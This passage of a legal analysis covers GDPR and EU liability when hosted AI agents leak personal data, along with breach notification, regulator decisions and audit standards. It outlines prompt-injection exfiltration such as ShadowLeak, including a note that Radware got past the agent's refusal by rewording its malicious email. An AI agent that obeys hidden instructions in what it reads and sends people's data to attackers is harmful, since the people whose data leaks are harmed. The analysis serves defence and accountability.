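Mondaq describes the opinion as rejecting the common practice of signing a data processing agreement and then considering the matter closed. The customer should keep the final decision on each sub-processor. In practice, this gives a small shop on standard terms little control. It can object to a new model provider, but the vendor is unlikely to redesign its service for one shop, so the shop may have to accept the provider or leave.

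The opinion also matters for agents that choose their own services. A customer can't have the details of every processor readily available if its agent may send personal data to a new one at any moment. The safest way to comply is to restrict the agent to services the customer has already checked, and the vendor needs to offer a setting for that.

If the vendor engages a model provider that fails in its data protection duties, Article 28(4) makes the vendor fully liable to the customer for that failure. The customer therefore doesn't have to pursue a company it has never dealt with.

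### Security, and who has to prove it

Article 32 requires the customer and the vendor each to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The shop could limit which emails the agent can read or require approval before it sends anything. The vendor could check each web address before the agent opens it and record the request.

The AEPD's guidance includes a minimum test, the "rule of 2", which others had adapted from browser security. An unsupervised agent should not be able to do all three of these things: read content that may contain an attack, access sensitive data, and act on the outside world. The shop's agent read email from strangers, had access to shoppers' details and could open any web address. Deep Research also had all three abilities when ShadowLeak worked against it. Either company could have removed one of them.

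The standard for appropriate security rises as defences improve. OpenAI published a description of its check on outgoing addresses in January 2026, so a vendor whose agents still open any address unchecked will find it harder to argue that its security reflects the state of the art.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-340/21 that a controller sued for compensation has to prove that its security was adequate. The claimant was one of more than six million people whose data appeared online in 2019 after hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. The court also held that a successful attack does not by itself show that a controller's security was inadequate. But a controller can't escape liability just because criminals caused the harm. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event.

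This burden is awkward for a customer of a hosted agent. If the shoppers sue, the shop has to defend security measures on servers it cannot inspect. It can produce its own settings, the contract and perhaps a summary of an audit report. But the court said judges must examine the actual measures, so general documents may not be enough, and the vendor has the details.

The shop also has conflicting interests. It wants to show that the vendor's security was good when defending itself against the shoppers' claims, but if it loses and tries to recover its money from the vendor, it has to show that the same security was bad. A careful shop would avoid insisting too firmly that the security was good before it has seen the vendor's records.

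The shoppers could sue the vendor instead, but it's less clear that the vendor would carry the same burden. The court relied partly on the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. That principle doesn't mention processors, although Article 32 applies to both.

### The notification clock

Under Article 33, a vendor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the customer "without undue delay". The customer must then notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The customer must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and must give reasons if it takes longer.

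Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, the customer counts as aware of a breach once the vendor has informed it. An earlier draft by the EDPB's predecessor would have started the customer's reporting period as soon as the vendor became aware. The final version is fairer to customers, who can't report a breach they don't know about, but it allows the time the vendor takes to inform the customer to be added to the time the customer has to report.

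Suppose the shop's agent leaks the addresses on 1 March. The vendor finds the suspicious request on 20 April at 10:00 and takes 48 hours, the maximum in Anthropic's terms, to tell the shop. The shop then has until 10:00 on 25 April to notify the regulator. The regulator could hear of the leak 55 days after it happened without either company missing a deadline.

The shop can report the leak to the regulator before it has a full account and add the rest in stages. It has to describe the likely consequences and, where possible, give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. Article 33 also requires it to document every breach, including those too minor to report. The vendor has to help, taking into account the information available to it.

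Article 34 gives the shop a separate duty to tell the shoppers, with a higher threshold. It must inform them without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. A leak of names and addresses might not meet that threshold, but it probably would if the emails also contained passwords or bank details.

If the vendor never notices the leak, neither notification period begins and the vendor hasn't broken its duty to notify, though it may still have broken Article 32. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the law's aims, call for measures to establish immediately whether a breach has happened. A vendor that runs agents for thousands of businesses and keeps no record of their web requests would struggle to show it had such measures. The shop could also be at fault if it never asked how the vendor detects leaks.

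Someone has to discover the leak before anyone can enforce Article 32. That could be a researcher, or a shopper who gets a convincing message about her table from a fraudster. The shop might also find the malicious email in its own mailbox, and would then need to investigate quickly and question the vendor. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred, and it allows a short investigation first. With a service-side leak, the shop may be unable to reach that certainty until the vendor answers.

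The law gives a vendor a weak incentive to search its records for breaches, because it must report any it finds and bear the cost and embarrassment that follow. If it doesn't search, it saves the expense of searching and risks a penalty only if somebody else finds the leak. Customers can partly correct this in the contract by requiring the vendor to monitor outgoing requests and to search its records whenever it learns of a flaw like ShadowLeak.

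### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator of a breach. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Controllers would also have to notify the regulator only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk", according to LexBlog (2025), whereas the current rule exempts only breaches that are unlikely to result in any risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls the higher threshold a significant change and notes that it would match the existing one for telling the people affected.

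Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, shows that earlier compromise texts had accepted the high-risk threshold but kept the 72-hour deadline so that regulators would hear quickly about the most sensitive breaches. The paper moved to a 96-hour deadline after several member states' governments asked for more simplification.

On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position proposes giving controllers 96 hours to report a breach and changing which breaches they have to report, but stresses that the current rules still apply. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own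 position. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Parliament was still undecided in late October, which left very little time to reach agreement by then.

The governments also rejected the Commission's idea of a single EU portal for reporting incidents. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would have its own entry point instead, and there would be an information point at EU level.

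The higher threshold could matter more to the shop than the extra day. The shop would probably have to report the leak of 400 addresses under the current rule, because a thief could use them for fraud, but under the proposed rule it might decide that the risk was not high and not report the leak.

There is a good case for the change, because regulators receive many reports of minor breaches and fewer reports would leave them more time for serious ones. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed other parts of the package but supported both the new threshold and the new deadline in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

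The case for reporting only high-risk breaches to regulators is weaker for hosted agents, where one flaw can cause small leaks at many customers. Suppose 500 shops each lose a few hundred addresses through the same agent. Each shop might decide that its own breach is not high-risk, and no shop can see the other 499. Regulators that now receive scattered reports naming the same vendor might then receive none. The vendor would still have to tell each customer, because the proposed changes concern the customer's report to the regulator, but it might be the only company that knew how far the leak had spread.

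The June working paper would also put more responsibility on vendors by extending Article 25 to processors. That article requires controllers to build data protection into the design and default settings of their processing. With the change, a vendor could break the GDPR by shipping an agent with careless defaults, whatever its contract said about the customer's choice of settings. In a dispute like the one between Capsule and Salesforce over human approval of emails, the customer could cite a legal duty as well as complain about poor design.

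### Who pays the people affected

Article 82 entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR to compensation, including for distress. In C-340/21 the court held that a well-founded fear that data will be misused can count as damage. A controller is liable for damage from processing that breaks the GDPR, but a processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. In a service-side leak the vendor may have done both.

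If both companies are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A shopper can claim full compensation from the shop without working out which company made which mistake. The company that pays can then claim back the other company's share under Article 82(5).

Suppose a larger retailer's agent leaks the records of 20,000 people, and a court awards each of them €100. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about that much in 2024 for people who had lost control of their data in a leak from Facebook. The retailer pays the full €2 million. A court later finds the vendor 70 per cent responsible, because it let the agent open any web address, and the retailer 30 per cent responsible, because it gave the agent access to far more records than the task required. The retailer can claim back €1.4 million from the vendor and bears the remaining €600,000.

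The vendor will probably reply that its contract limits its liability to one year's fees. The table assumes fees of €240,000.

| Hypothetical case | First payment to the people affected | Claimed back afterwards | Customer's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays, cap does not apply | €2,000,000 from the customer | €1,400,000 from the vendor | €600,000 | €1,400,000 |
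| Customer pays, cap applies | €2,000,000 from the customer | €240,000 from the vendor | €1,760,000 | €240,000 |
| Vendor pays | €2,000,000 from the vendor | €600,000 from the customer | €600,000 | €1,400,000 |

The cap can't reduce what the people affected receive, because they never agreed to it. Whether it can block the retailer's claim is uncertain, since Article 82(5) doesn't mention contracts. The vendor can argue that the GDPR exists to protect individuals, who already have their compensation, and that two businesses are free to divide a loss as they like. The retailer can answer that the article gives it a right to recover the vendor's share, that a vendor's standard terms shouldn't cancel a right created by EU law, and that the cap leaves it paying 88 per cent of the cost when it was 30 per cent at fault.

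I expect a clearly worded liability cap would often hold between two businesses, but some national laws restrict caps in standard terms, especially for gross negligence. The contract may also include the Commission's standard clauses for transferring personal data outside the EU, which make each company liable to the other for damage it causes by breaking them. According to the Commission's guidance, a cap elsewhere in the contract may not contradict or undermine those clauses. A customer still negotiating could avoid the argument by having the contract exclude claims under Article 82(5) from the cap.

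The last row of the table shows that the result may depend on whom the affected people sue. If they sue the vendor and win, the vendor pays them directly, and a cap on what it owes the retailer doesn't limit that payment. The vendor might then try to make the retailer pay the rest under an indemnity in their contract, such as the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for claims relating to customer content. But most people sue the company they know, as most plaintiffs did in the American cases over stolen Salesforce data.

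Two problems could reduce the €1.4 million even without a cap. First, the GDPR has no formula for dividing responsibility, so the retailer needs evidence of what the vendor did wrong, and the vendor holds most of that evidence. Second, Article 82(5) covers only compensation paid to the people affected. To recover the cost of lawyers, notices and lost business, the retailer has to rely on the contract, where the cap is more likely to apply.

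### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give individuals another way to get compensation for harm from software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

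These rules probably don't cover a service-side leak, though they would suit its victims well. The directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A leak normally leaves the original data intact, and the directive's recitals distinguish data leaks from the destruction of data and refer to the GDPR for leaks. A family might have a claim under the directive if an agent deleted their photographs, but if it sent them to a stranger, the family would normally have to use Article 82, unless the leak caused harm the directive does cover, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. The shop can't use the directive, because only individuals can claim.

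## Regulators' decisions against customers and against vendors

The GDPR gives duties to both customer and vendor, so a regulator that investigates a leak has to decide whose failure it was. As of early December 2026, no data protection regulator appears to have published a decision on a leak from a hosted agent. The best guide to how a regulator would decide is older cases in which an organisation relied on a supplier's software or servers, though these apply only by analogy.

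### The AI cases of 2026

On 14 September 2026 the AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a breach carried out with an AI agent. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent logged in to an organisation's application, found a flaw on its own, and could then change personal data and access invoices. The agent was an outside attacker's tool, not a service the organisation had bought. These details come from the organisation's notification, which the AEPD has yet to analyse.

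A Danish case comes closer because it concerns an organisation's own use of AI. In June 2026 Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, began investigating the municipality of Kerteminde after press reports. The municipality had restricted its computers to one AI tool and banned staff from entering personal data into it. According to Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), the regulator told Kerteminde that instructions and bans are generally not enough without suitable safeguards, which may include technical ones, and closed the case without further action.

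Datatilsynet suggests that organisations log their employees' use of AI and carry out spot checks. These measures would catch an employee who pastes a citizen's file into a chatbot, but would do much less to reveal a leak from the vendor's servers.

### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

The most detailed decision against a customer concerns the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces a separate regulation for EU institutions that closely follows the GDPR. An earlier EDPS investigation found that the institutions lacked meaningful audit rights and could not control which sub-processors Microsoft used (EDPS, 2020). A new contract in 2021 added detailed audit provisions. The EDPS welcomed them, but opened a second investigation that May because several of its most serious concerns seemed to remain.

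The resulting decision, EDPS (2024), found that the Commission didn't know or control enough about what Microsoft did with personal data, though it did not accuse the Commission of leaking any. The contract did not specify which types of data Microsoft could collect for which purposes, so the Commission could not ensure that Microsoft acted only on its instructions. The Commission had not worked out which data would go to which recipients in which countries outside the EU. It also had not made sure that Microsoft and its sub-processors would disclose data only where EU law allowed.

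The part of the dispute most relevant to hosted agents concerned logs. Microsoft's servers automatically record hundreds of kinds of user activity, such as opening a file, deleting an email or joining a call. The EDPS thought these records could let someone track people's activity "in extreme detail". Microsoft would not give the Commission a full list of the types of personal data in them. According to the Commission, Microsoft argued that a list would help attackers and help competitors copy its technology. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary also said an exhaustive list was impossible because its systems generated the data automatically. It offered examples, excerpts and online documentation instead.

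None of this satisfied the EDPS. The excerpts covered only what Microsoft had selected, and Microsoft conceded that the documentation was not exhaustive. The claim that a list was impossible added to the concern, because it suggested that neither Microsoft nor the Commission fully knew what Microsoft was processing. On secrecy, the Commission should have found out why a non-disclosure agreement would not protect Microsoft's interests well enough, but it couldn't show that it had asked.

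The EDPS also stated a general rule that if a vendor (the processor) does not let the customer (the controller) meet its legal obligations, the customer should ensure that the processing "does not take place". An exception applies when another fundamental right, such as the vendor's intellectual property, prevents the customer from meeting those obligations. Even then, the customer itself must show that the secrecy is necessary and proportionate before the processing goes ahead.

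The Commission replied that a contract for a complex service has to be flexible because nobody can foresee every development. The EDPS accepted that a contract cannot cover every situation. But during the investigation, the Commission had given more precise explanations of vague phrases such as "making improvement to user productivity", which suggested that it could have done so in the contract.

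Vendors of agents could make a stronger case for flexibility, since an agent chooses its tools and websites as it works. On the EDPS's reasoning, a contract might not have to name every web address, but it would still have to specify the types of personal data the agent may send and the purposes for which it may send them. The EDPS also criticised the Commission's contract for not mentioning AI, which Microsoft was using to suggest text in Outlook and Word.

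The EDPS reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it. The regulator ordered the Commission to suspend, from 9 December 2024, data flows to Microsoft companies and sub-processors in non-EU countries whose data protection the EU had not recognised as adequate. By the same date, the Commission had to map its data transfers and bring its contract and safeguards into line with the law. A Commission spokesman said complying seemed likely to undermine its "mobile and integrated IT services", according to Brussels Signal's *EC accused of breaking own data protection rules again* (2024).

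The case closed on 11 July 2025. In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, told the Commission that it was "now in control of what happens" in its use of the software (Wiewiórowski, 2025). He based this on new contract terms and practical changes. The Commission had specified the types of data to be processed and the purposes, and had given binding instructions that also covered Microsoft's sub-processors. It had taken measures to keep these limits in place if Microsoft changed how its services worked. The contract now listed the countries that could receive data, and Microsoft had finished setting up its system for keeping data within Europe, with some exceptions. The Commission and Microsoft had also documented the few transfers since December 2024 to countries without recognised protection.

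None of the measures that Wiewiórowski lists would let the Commission observe Microsoft's servers itself. Control in this sense means that the customer has decided what the vendor may do, bound the vendor to it, and obtained evidence that the vendor complies. A customer of a hosted agent could meet that standard and still be unable to trace a single leaked request. The closure covered only the rules at issue in the case and did not confirm that the Commission complied with all the others, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025).

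The furniture shop has far less bargaining power than the Commission, which still needed 16 months after the decision, and Microsoft's cooperation, to fix the problems. A regulator might also demand less of the shop, because the EDPS gave weight to the Commission's position as a public institution responsible for the data of tens of thousands of people. But the underlying duty under the GDPR is the same, and the EDPS notes that German regulators had reached similar conclusions about Microsoft's data processing agreement in 2022. Although the shop can't rewrite its vendor's contract, it can ask what the vendor records and where the agent may send data, keep the answers, and leave the most sensitive mailboxes unconnected if it gets none.

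Microsoft received no penalty, although its refusal to provide a full list was a large part of the problem. The decision examined only the Commission's responsibility as controller, so the absence of a penalty doesn't mean the EDPS approved of Microsoft's conduct.

### Customers that did not use the protections they had

South Korea's privacy regulator has fined customers of a hosted service after a data theft. On 11 February 2026, it fined the Korean businesses of Louis Vuitton, Dior and Tiffany a total of about 36 billion won ($25 million). About 3.6 million people were affected at Louis Vuitton and 1.95 million at Dior, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission imposed administrative fines against Louis Vuitton*. Hackers had targeted the brands' Salesforce systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Dior, Louis Vuitton, Tiffany Fined $25 Million in South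 Korea*.

The regulator found that the brands had used the service without taking the security measures that Korean law requires. According to Digital Today's *Korea privacy watchdog fines Louis Vuitton, Dior, Tiffany*, the regulator said companies must give staff only the access they need, restrict the IP addresses from which people can log in, and use secure login methods such as one-time passwords. It also said that buying hosted software neither removes nor transfers a company's responsibility, and that the company must make sufficient use of the protections the service provides.

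This reasoning would apply easily to agents. If a vendor offers a setting that requires a person to approve every outgoing email, and a customer that handles medical records turns it off, the customer would struggle to blame the vendor alone. The reasoning would apply less well to ShadowLeak, where Radware found no restriction on the addresses the agent could open.

A customer can also be at fault before any data is stolen. Poland's regulator fined the courier company DPD because it had no data processing agreements with the outside carriers it used, according to Lexology's *DPD fined in Poland over processor agreement failures amid intensifying enforcement* (2026).

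### Advanced and Capita

In the UK, the ICO has recently fined two large suppliers for poor security. One of them, Advanced Computer Software, provides software to the NHS and other healthcare organisations and processes personal data on their behalf. In August 2022, ransomware attackers got into its health and care subsidiary through a customer's account that had no multi-factor authentication, a second check after the password. They took data on 79,404 people. For 890 people receiving care at home, the data included instructions for getting into their homes, according to the ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025).

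The ICO held Advanced's subsidiary responsible for gaps in MFA, inadequate patching and incomplete vulnerability scanning. Advanced might have blamed the customer whose account the attackers used, because the attackers had valid credentials for it, as Taylor Wessing's *The ICO's first processor fine* explains. The fine was the ICO's first on a processor under the UK GDPR, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025).

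The Korean regulator blamed the brands, which were customers, over security measures that included secure login. It expected them to use protections that their service already offered. The ICO blamed a vendor, Advanced, which it expected to extend MFA to every external connection to its systems. The two decisions are compatible if responsibility depends on who could have fixed the weakness.

Capita Pension Solutions handles personal data for more than 600 organisations that provide pension schemes, and its 2023 breach shows how much can go wrong where customers can't see it. On 22 March 2023 an employee of the Capita group unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to quarantine the device. Its target for responding to such alerts was one hour. The attacker later copied nearly a terabyte of data.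 The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that the breach affected 6.6 million people and 325 pension organisations.

The ICO also found older problems. Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into levels, which let the attacker move between parts of the network. Capita had not fixed this weakness despite at least three warnings. Its security team was understaffed. Capita tested systems holding millions of records for weaknesses only when it first set them up, and the units that ran the tests did not share the results.

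Neither announcement includes a penalty for a customer. The attack on Advanced still harmed its customers, disrupting the NHS 111 advice line and leaving some healthcare staff unable to open patient records. The ICO used the Capita case to tell organisations to check the agreements and responsibilities between controllers and processors.

### The French fines

In December 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined two suppliers whose customers had reported breaches to it. One was Nexpublica, which makes software that French departments use to handle applications from disabled people. In November 2022, users of the online portal found they could open other people's documents. The CNIL's *Data security* (2025) attributes most of the flaws to ignorance of basic security principles. Nexpublica already knew about the flaws from several audit reports, but fixed them only after the breaches.

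The other was Mobius Solutions, an Israeli company trading as Optimove, which had run personalised advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer. After the contract ended, Mobius kept a copy of Deezer's user data, which later appeared on the dark web. The copy held data on 46.9 million people, 9.8 million of them in France, according to PPC Land's *Deezer's marketing partner hit with €1 million in processor violations*. Deezer reported the breach in November 2022.

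Mobius said that three employees had copied the data without its knowledge. The CNIL still held the company responsible because the copy was on its own systems (CNIL, *Data breach*, 2025). A vendor that blamed a leak on its agent's independent decision would probably be held responsible too. Mobius had also used the data to improve its own service. It argued that its contract covered this use, but the CNIL found no clause allowing it without Deezer's instructions. Although a processor can become a controller when it uses data for its own purposes, the CNIL fined Mobius as a processor. It also found that Mobius had not kept the record of processing activities required by the GDPR.

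| Vendor | People affected | Fine first proposed | Final fine | Final fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 79,404 | £6.09 million | £3.07 million | About £39 |
| Capita | 6.6 million | £45 million | £14 million | About £2 |
| Nexpublica | Not announced | Not announced | €1.7 million | Unknown |
| Mobius Solutions | 46.9 million | Not announced | €1 million | About €0.02 |

Capita's fine was £8 million for the parent company and £6 million for the pensions business. The ICO cut Advanced's proposed fine by half and Capita's by more than two thirds. It credited both companies for working with the authorities after the attacks and for helping the people or organisations affected, and both agreed not to appeal. The CNIL considered the seriousness of the failures and the company's finances as well as the number of people affected, which is why Mobius's fine per person could be so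 low.

Vendors may see such fines as a small risk. The CNIL received 5,629 breach notifications in 2024. Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026) counts four significant fines in the two months from December 2025. The two largest, €5 million and €42 million, went to France's public employment body and a major internet provider, not to these vendors.

### Whether "we could not see" is an excuse

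In these decisions, regulators divided blame mostly according to what each company could have done. They blamed customers for matters that customers could settle before handing over data, such as the contract and its instructions, or could control afterwards through their own settings. They blamed vendors for unfixed weaknesses, slow responses and unauthorised uses of data inside systems the vendors ran.

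The EDPS rejected the Commission's lack of information as an excuse, but the Commission's fault was agreeing in advance to go without that information. No regulator in these decisions punished a customer for failing to notice a particular event inside a vendor's network. The pension organisations could not have quarantined Capita's infected device, and Deezer could not have seen a copy that Mobius made on its own systems. Regulators could reasonably treat a leak like ShadowLeak the same way, and ask the customer only whether it chose the vendor carefully, asked about outgoing requests and limited what the agent could read.

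The evidence that customers escape blame is weaker than it looks, because a regulator may have criticised a customer privately or closed a case against it without an announcement. Deezer and the customers of Nexpublica also improved their own position by reporting the breaches.

A vendor of hosted agents could argue that prompt injection is different from the weaknesses in these cases, because no vendor knows how to stop every hidden instruction, whereas MFA was a standard defence that Advanced had already installed elsewhere. This is a good argument against blaming a vendor whenever an injection succeeds, but a poor one if the vendor left a specific flaw open after receiving a report of it, as Capita and Nexpublica did, or ignored a known way to block suspicious outgoing requests.

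All four of the vendors' breaches also had visible signs. Ransomware disrupted Advanced and Capita, portal users saw strangers' documents, and Deezer's data appeared on the dark web. A service-side leak may produce no such sign, so the regulator may never have a case to decide.

### The Irish statement on agents and private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On 4 December 2026 it announced that it had raised "critical data protection concerns" with several of them about AI agents. An agent connected to someone's email or direct messages can read what other people wrote to that person, and those people, like the shoppers who write to the furniture shop, probably don't know the agent exists.

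The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reports that several companies have committed not to train their AI models on data that agents extracted from private messages. They had planned to, but the DPC told them that such training does not comply with the GDPR. The DPC also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records, but its discussions on that subject continue. It did not name the companies or publish the commitments.

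The DPC secured these promises through discussion, without a fine or a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. It often handles AI products this way. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, for getting products changed before they launch. This can protect people sooner than the fines on Advanced and Capita, which came more than two years after the attacks. But an unpublished commitment gives a customer little to rely on in a dispute with its vendor.

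The statement concerns model training, not leaks, so a vendor could keep every promise in it and still run an agent that sends a shopper's address to a stranger. The DPC says it will keep working with other European regulators to assess other data protection issues with agents, and will take further regulatory action where necessary.

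## Assurance reports and audit rights: SOC 2 and the EU's financial-sector rules

A regulator that investigates a leak may ask how carefully the customer chose its vendor. Few customers inspect a vendor themselves. They usually send it a questionnaire, read an outside auditor's report and have a lawyer review the contract. EU law puts banks, insurers and other financial firms in a stronger position by requiring their contracts for important services to let them inspect the vendor.

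### Questionnaires and contract review

In a security questionnaire, the vendor describes its own practices, including whether it encrypts data, who can open customers' content and how quickly it fixes flaws. The answers are easy to obtain and can expose obvious gaps, but nobody outside the vendor has checked them. A false answer might support a later legal claim.

Standard questions also suit ordinary software better than agents. A vendor could truthfully answer that it encrypts all data in transit, yet its agent could still send a shopper's address to a thief over an encrypted connection. The furniture shop would learn more by asking which web addresses the agent can open without approval, whether the vendor records each request, and how long it keeps those records.

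Even a relevant answer may be too vague to check. "Our agent is safe," for instance, doesn't specify a policy to test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before anyone can test that claim, the firm has to specify the exact policy, the emails and dates the claim covers, the records that would show whether it is true, and who writes those records.

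Reviewing the contract shows a customer what it can demand later, but not how the vendor behaves now. Under the standard terms described earlier, an OpenAI or Anthropic customer can normally demand at most one audit a year.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 is the most familiar assurance report for cloud services. An independent accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The vendor chooses which of the others to include, and it also chooses and pays the auditor.

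The criteria are broad goals, such as restricting access to data, and each vendor designs its own controls to meet them. Two vendors can therefore both have clean reports while protecting data quite differently. Each report contains the vendor's description of its system, a list of its controls, and the auditor's opinion.

In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often 6 or 12 months. Suppose a vendor promises to remove departing employees' access within a day. The auditor would look at the procedure for a Type I report, and for a Type II report might also pick 25 people who had left and check when each one lost access. If two of them kept it for a week, the auditor would list this as an exception but might still give a clean opinion, so a customer should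 read the test results as well as the opinion.

Suppose the furniture shop's vendor sends it a Type II report for January to June 2026, but launched its agent in August. The auditor never examined the agent. Vendors often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked the letter. Even if the dates fit, the shop needs to check whether the system description mentions the agent, since the audit may have covered only the vendor's chatbot.

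The vendor can also leave its subcontractors out of the audit's scope. If it "carves out" the model provider and the cloud host, the auditor examines how the vendor monitors those companies but does not test their controls. The shop would need their reports too, especially if a subcontractor runs the agent's browser, because the shoppers' addresses leaked through it.

Near the system description, the shop should find a list of controls that the vendor assumes its customers operate. These might include limiting who can connect a mailbox and cancelling former employees' access tokens. If the shop doesn't do these things, it can't rely fully on the auditor's conclusion. The shop may be unable to operate some of these controls. For example, a vendor might assume that customers review what their agents do, even though its logs don't show them every web request.

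The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets detailed rules for financial firms that are also a useful checklist for anyone reading a vendor's audit report. A firm that relies on such a report for a critical or important function must make sure that it is current and covers the systems and controls the firm considers key. The firm must also be satisfied that the auditor is competent and has tested whether the key controls work in practice. A Type I report would not meet the testing requirement. The firm also needs a contractual right to have the report's scope changed, which a small business on standard terms is unlikely to get.

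### The allegations against Delve

A customer reading a SOC 2 report has to trust that the auditor carried out the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous source accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits, of faking those audits. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions, and used audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks.

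The allegations rest largely on a leak from late 2025. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes a publicly accessible spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports, in which the auditors' conclusions and test results were already filled in. Of 494 leaked reports, 493 were nearly identical and had the same typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

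Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. This is partly plausible, since much of a SOC 2 report is standard wording and reports copied from the same template would share its typing errors. But a template doesn't explain why a draft would already contain test results, which an auditor can know only after testing that particular company.

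Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, has since cut ties with it, and a class action has followed, according to WeMoral. Several customers said they were moving to rival services. None of this proves the allegations, which remain disputed.

If the allegations are true, the reports misled both the companies that bought them and those companies' customers, who had relied on them when deciding whom to trust with data. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them. A shop that chose its agent vendor because of a fake report could tell a regulator that it had been deceived. The regulator might still ask whether the shop had looked up the audit firm's licence or asked the firm to confirm the report, both of which take only a few minutes.

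*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, a commentary whose author had not verified the allegations, argues that the industry had already turned SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise". Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, sees a gap between what a SOC 2 report says and what happens inside the vendor. An honest audit narrows this gap only for the controls the auditor examined.

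### Testing an agent against hidden instructions

A SOC 2 auditor doesn't have to attack the agent. If the vendor lists a check on outgoing web addresses among its controls, the auditor can test whether it was working; otherwise, the auditor may never consider the problem. Vendors often also hire security testers to try to break into their systems, but the auditor normally confirms only that this testing took place and that the vendor dealt with the results. The testers may have attacked the website and network without ever sending the agent a malicious email. A vendor could therefore have a clean report while its agent was open to an attack like ShadowLeak.

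AIUC-1, a newer standard from the company AIUC, is presented as a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and covers risks outside the scope of existing certifications, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance says the assessment also covers access controls, monitoring, and safeguards against data leaks and unauthorised training.

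The assessment combines a review of the vendor with attacks on its product. The standards body BSI says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits the vendor's policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an audit firm, describes technical tests for prompt injection, unsafe tool use and data leakage. The vendor fixes the weaknesses found, Sensiba checks all the evidence against the standard, and AIUC issues the certificate.

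For a customer of a hosted agent, these tests are much more relevant than a check on when former employees lost their access. But ShadowLeak illustrates one of their limits. Radware succeeded only by rewording its email after the agent refused. A tester with a fixed set of malicious emails might have stopped at the refusal and passed the agent. A customer should ask how many attacks the testers tried, whether they adapted them to this agent, and how many still worked after the vendor's fixes.

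The result can also go out of date quickly, since the vendor may change the model or add a connector the week after the test. arc42's *AIUC-1* includes the standard in a catalogue of quality standards because the topic is important, but cautions that it is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company. The certificate is better evidence than a questionnaire, but the standard is new, and nobody yet has a long record of how often certified agents leak.

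### What DORA requires in the contract

Customers in the financial sector can get more than the documents a vendor chooses to share, under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers technology of all kinds, including hosted agents, and protects commercial data as well as personal data. It doesn't apply to the furniture shop, so suppose instead that an insurer connects a hosted agent to its claims mailbox.

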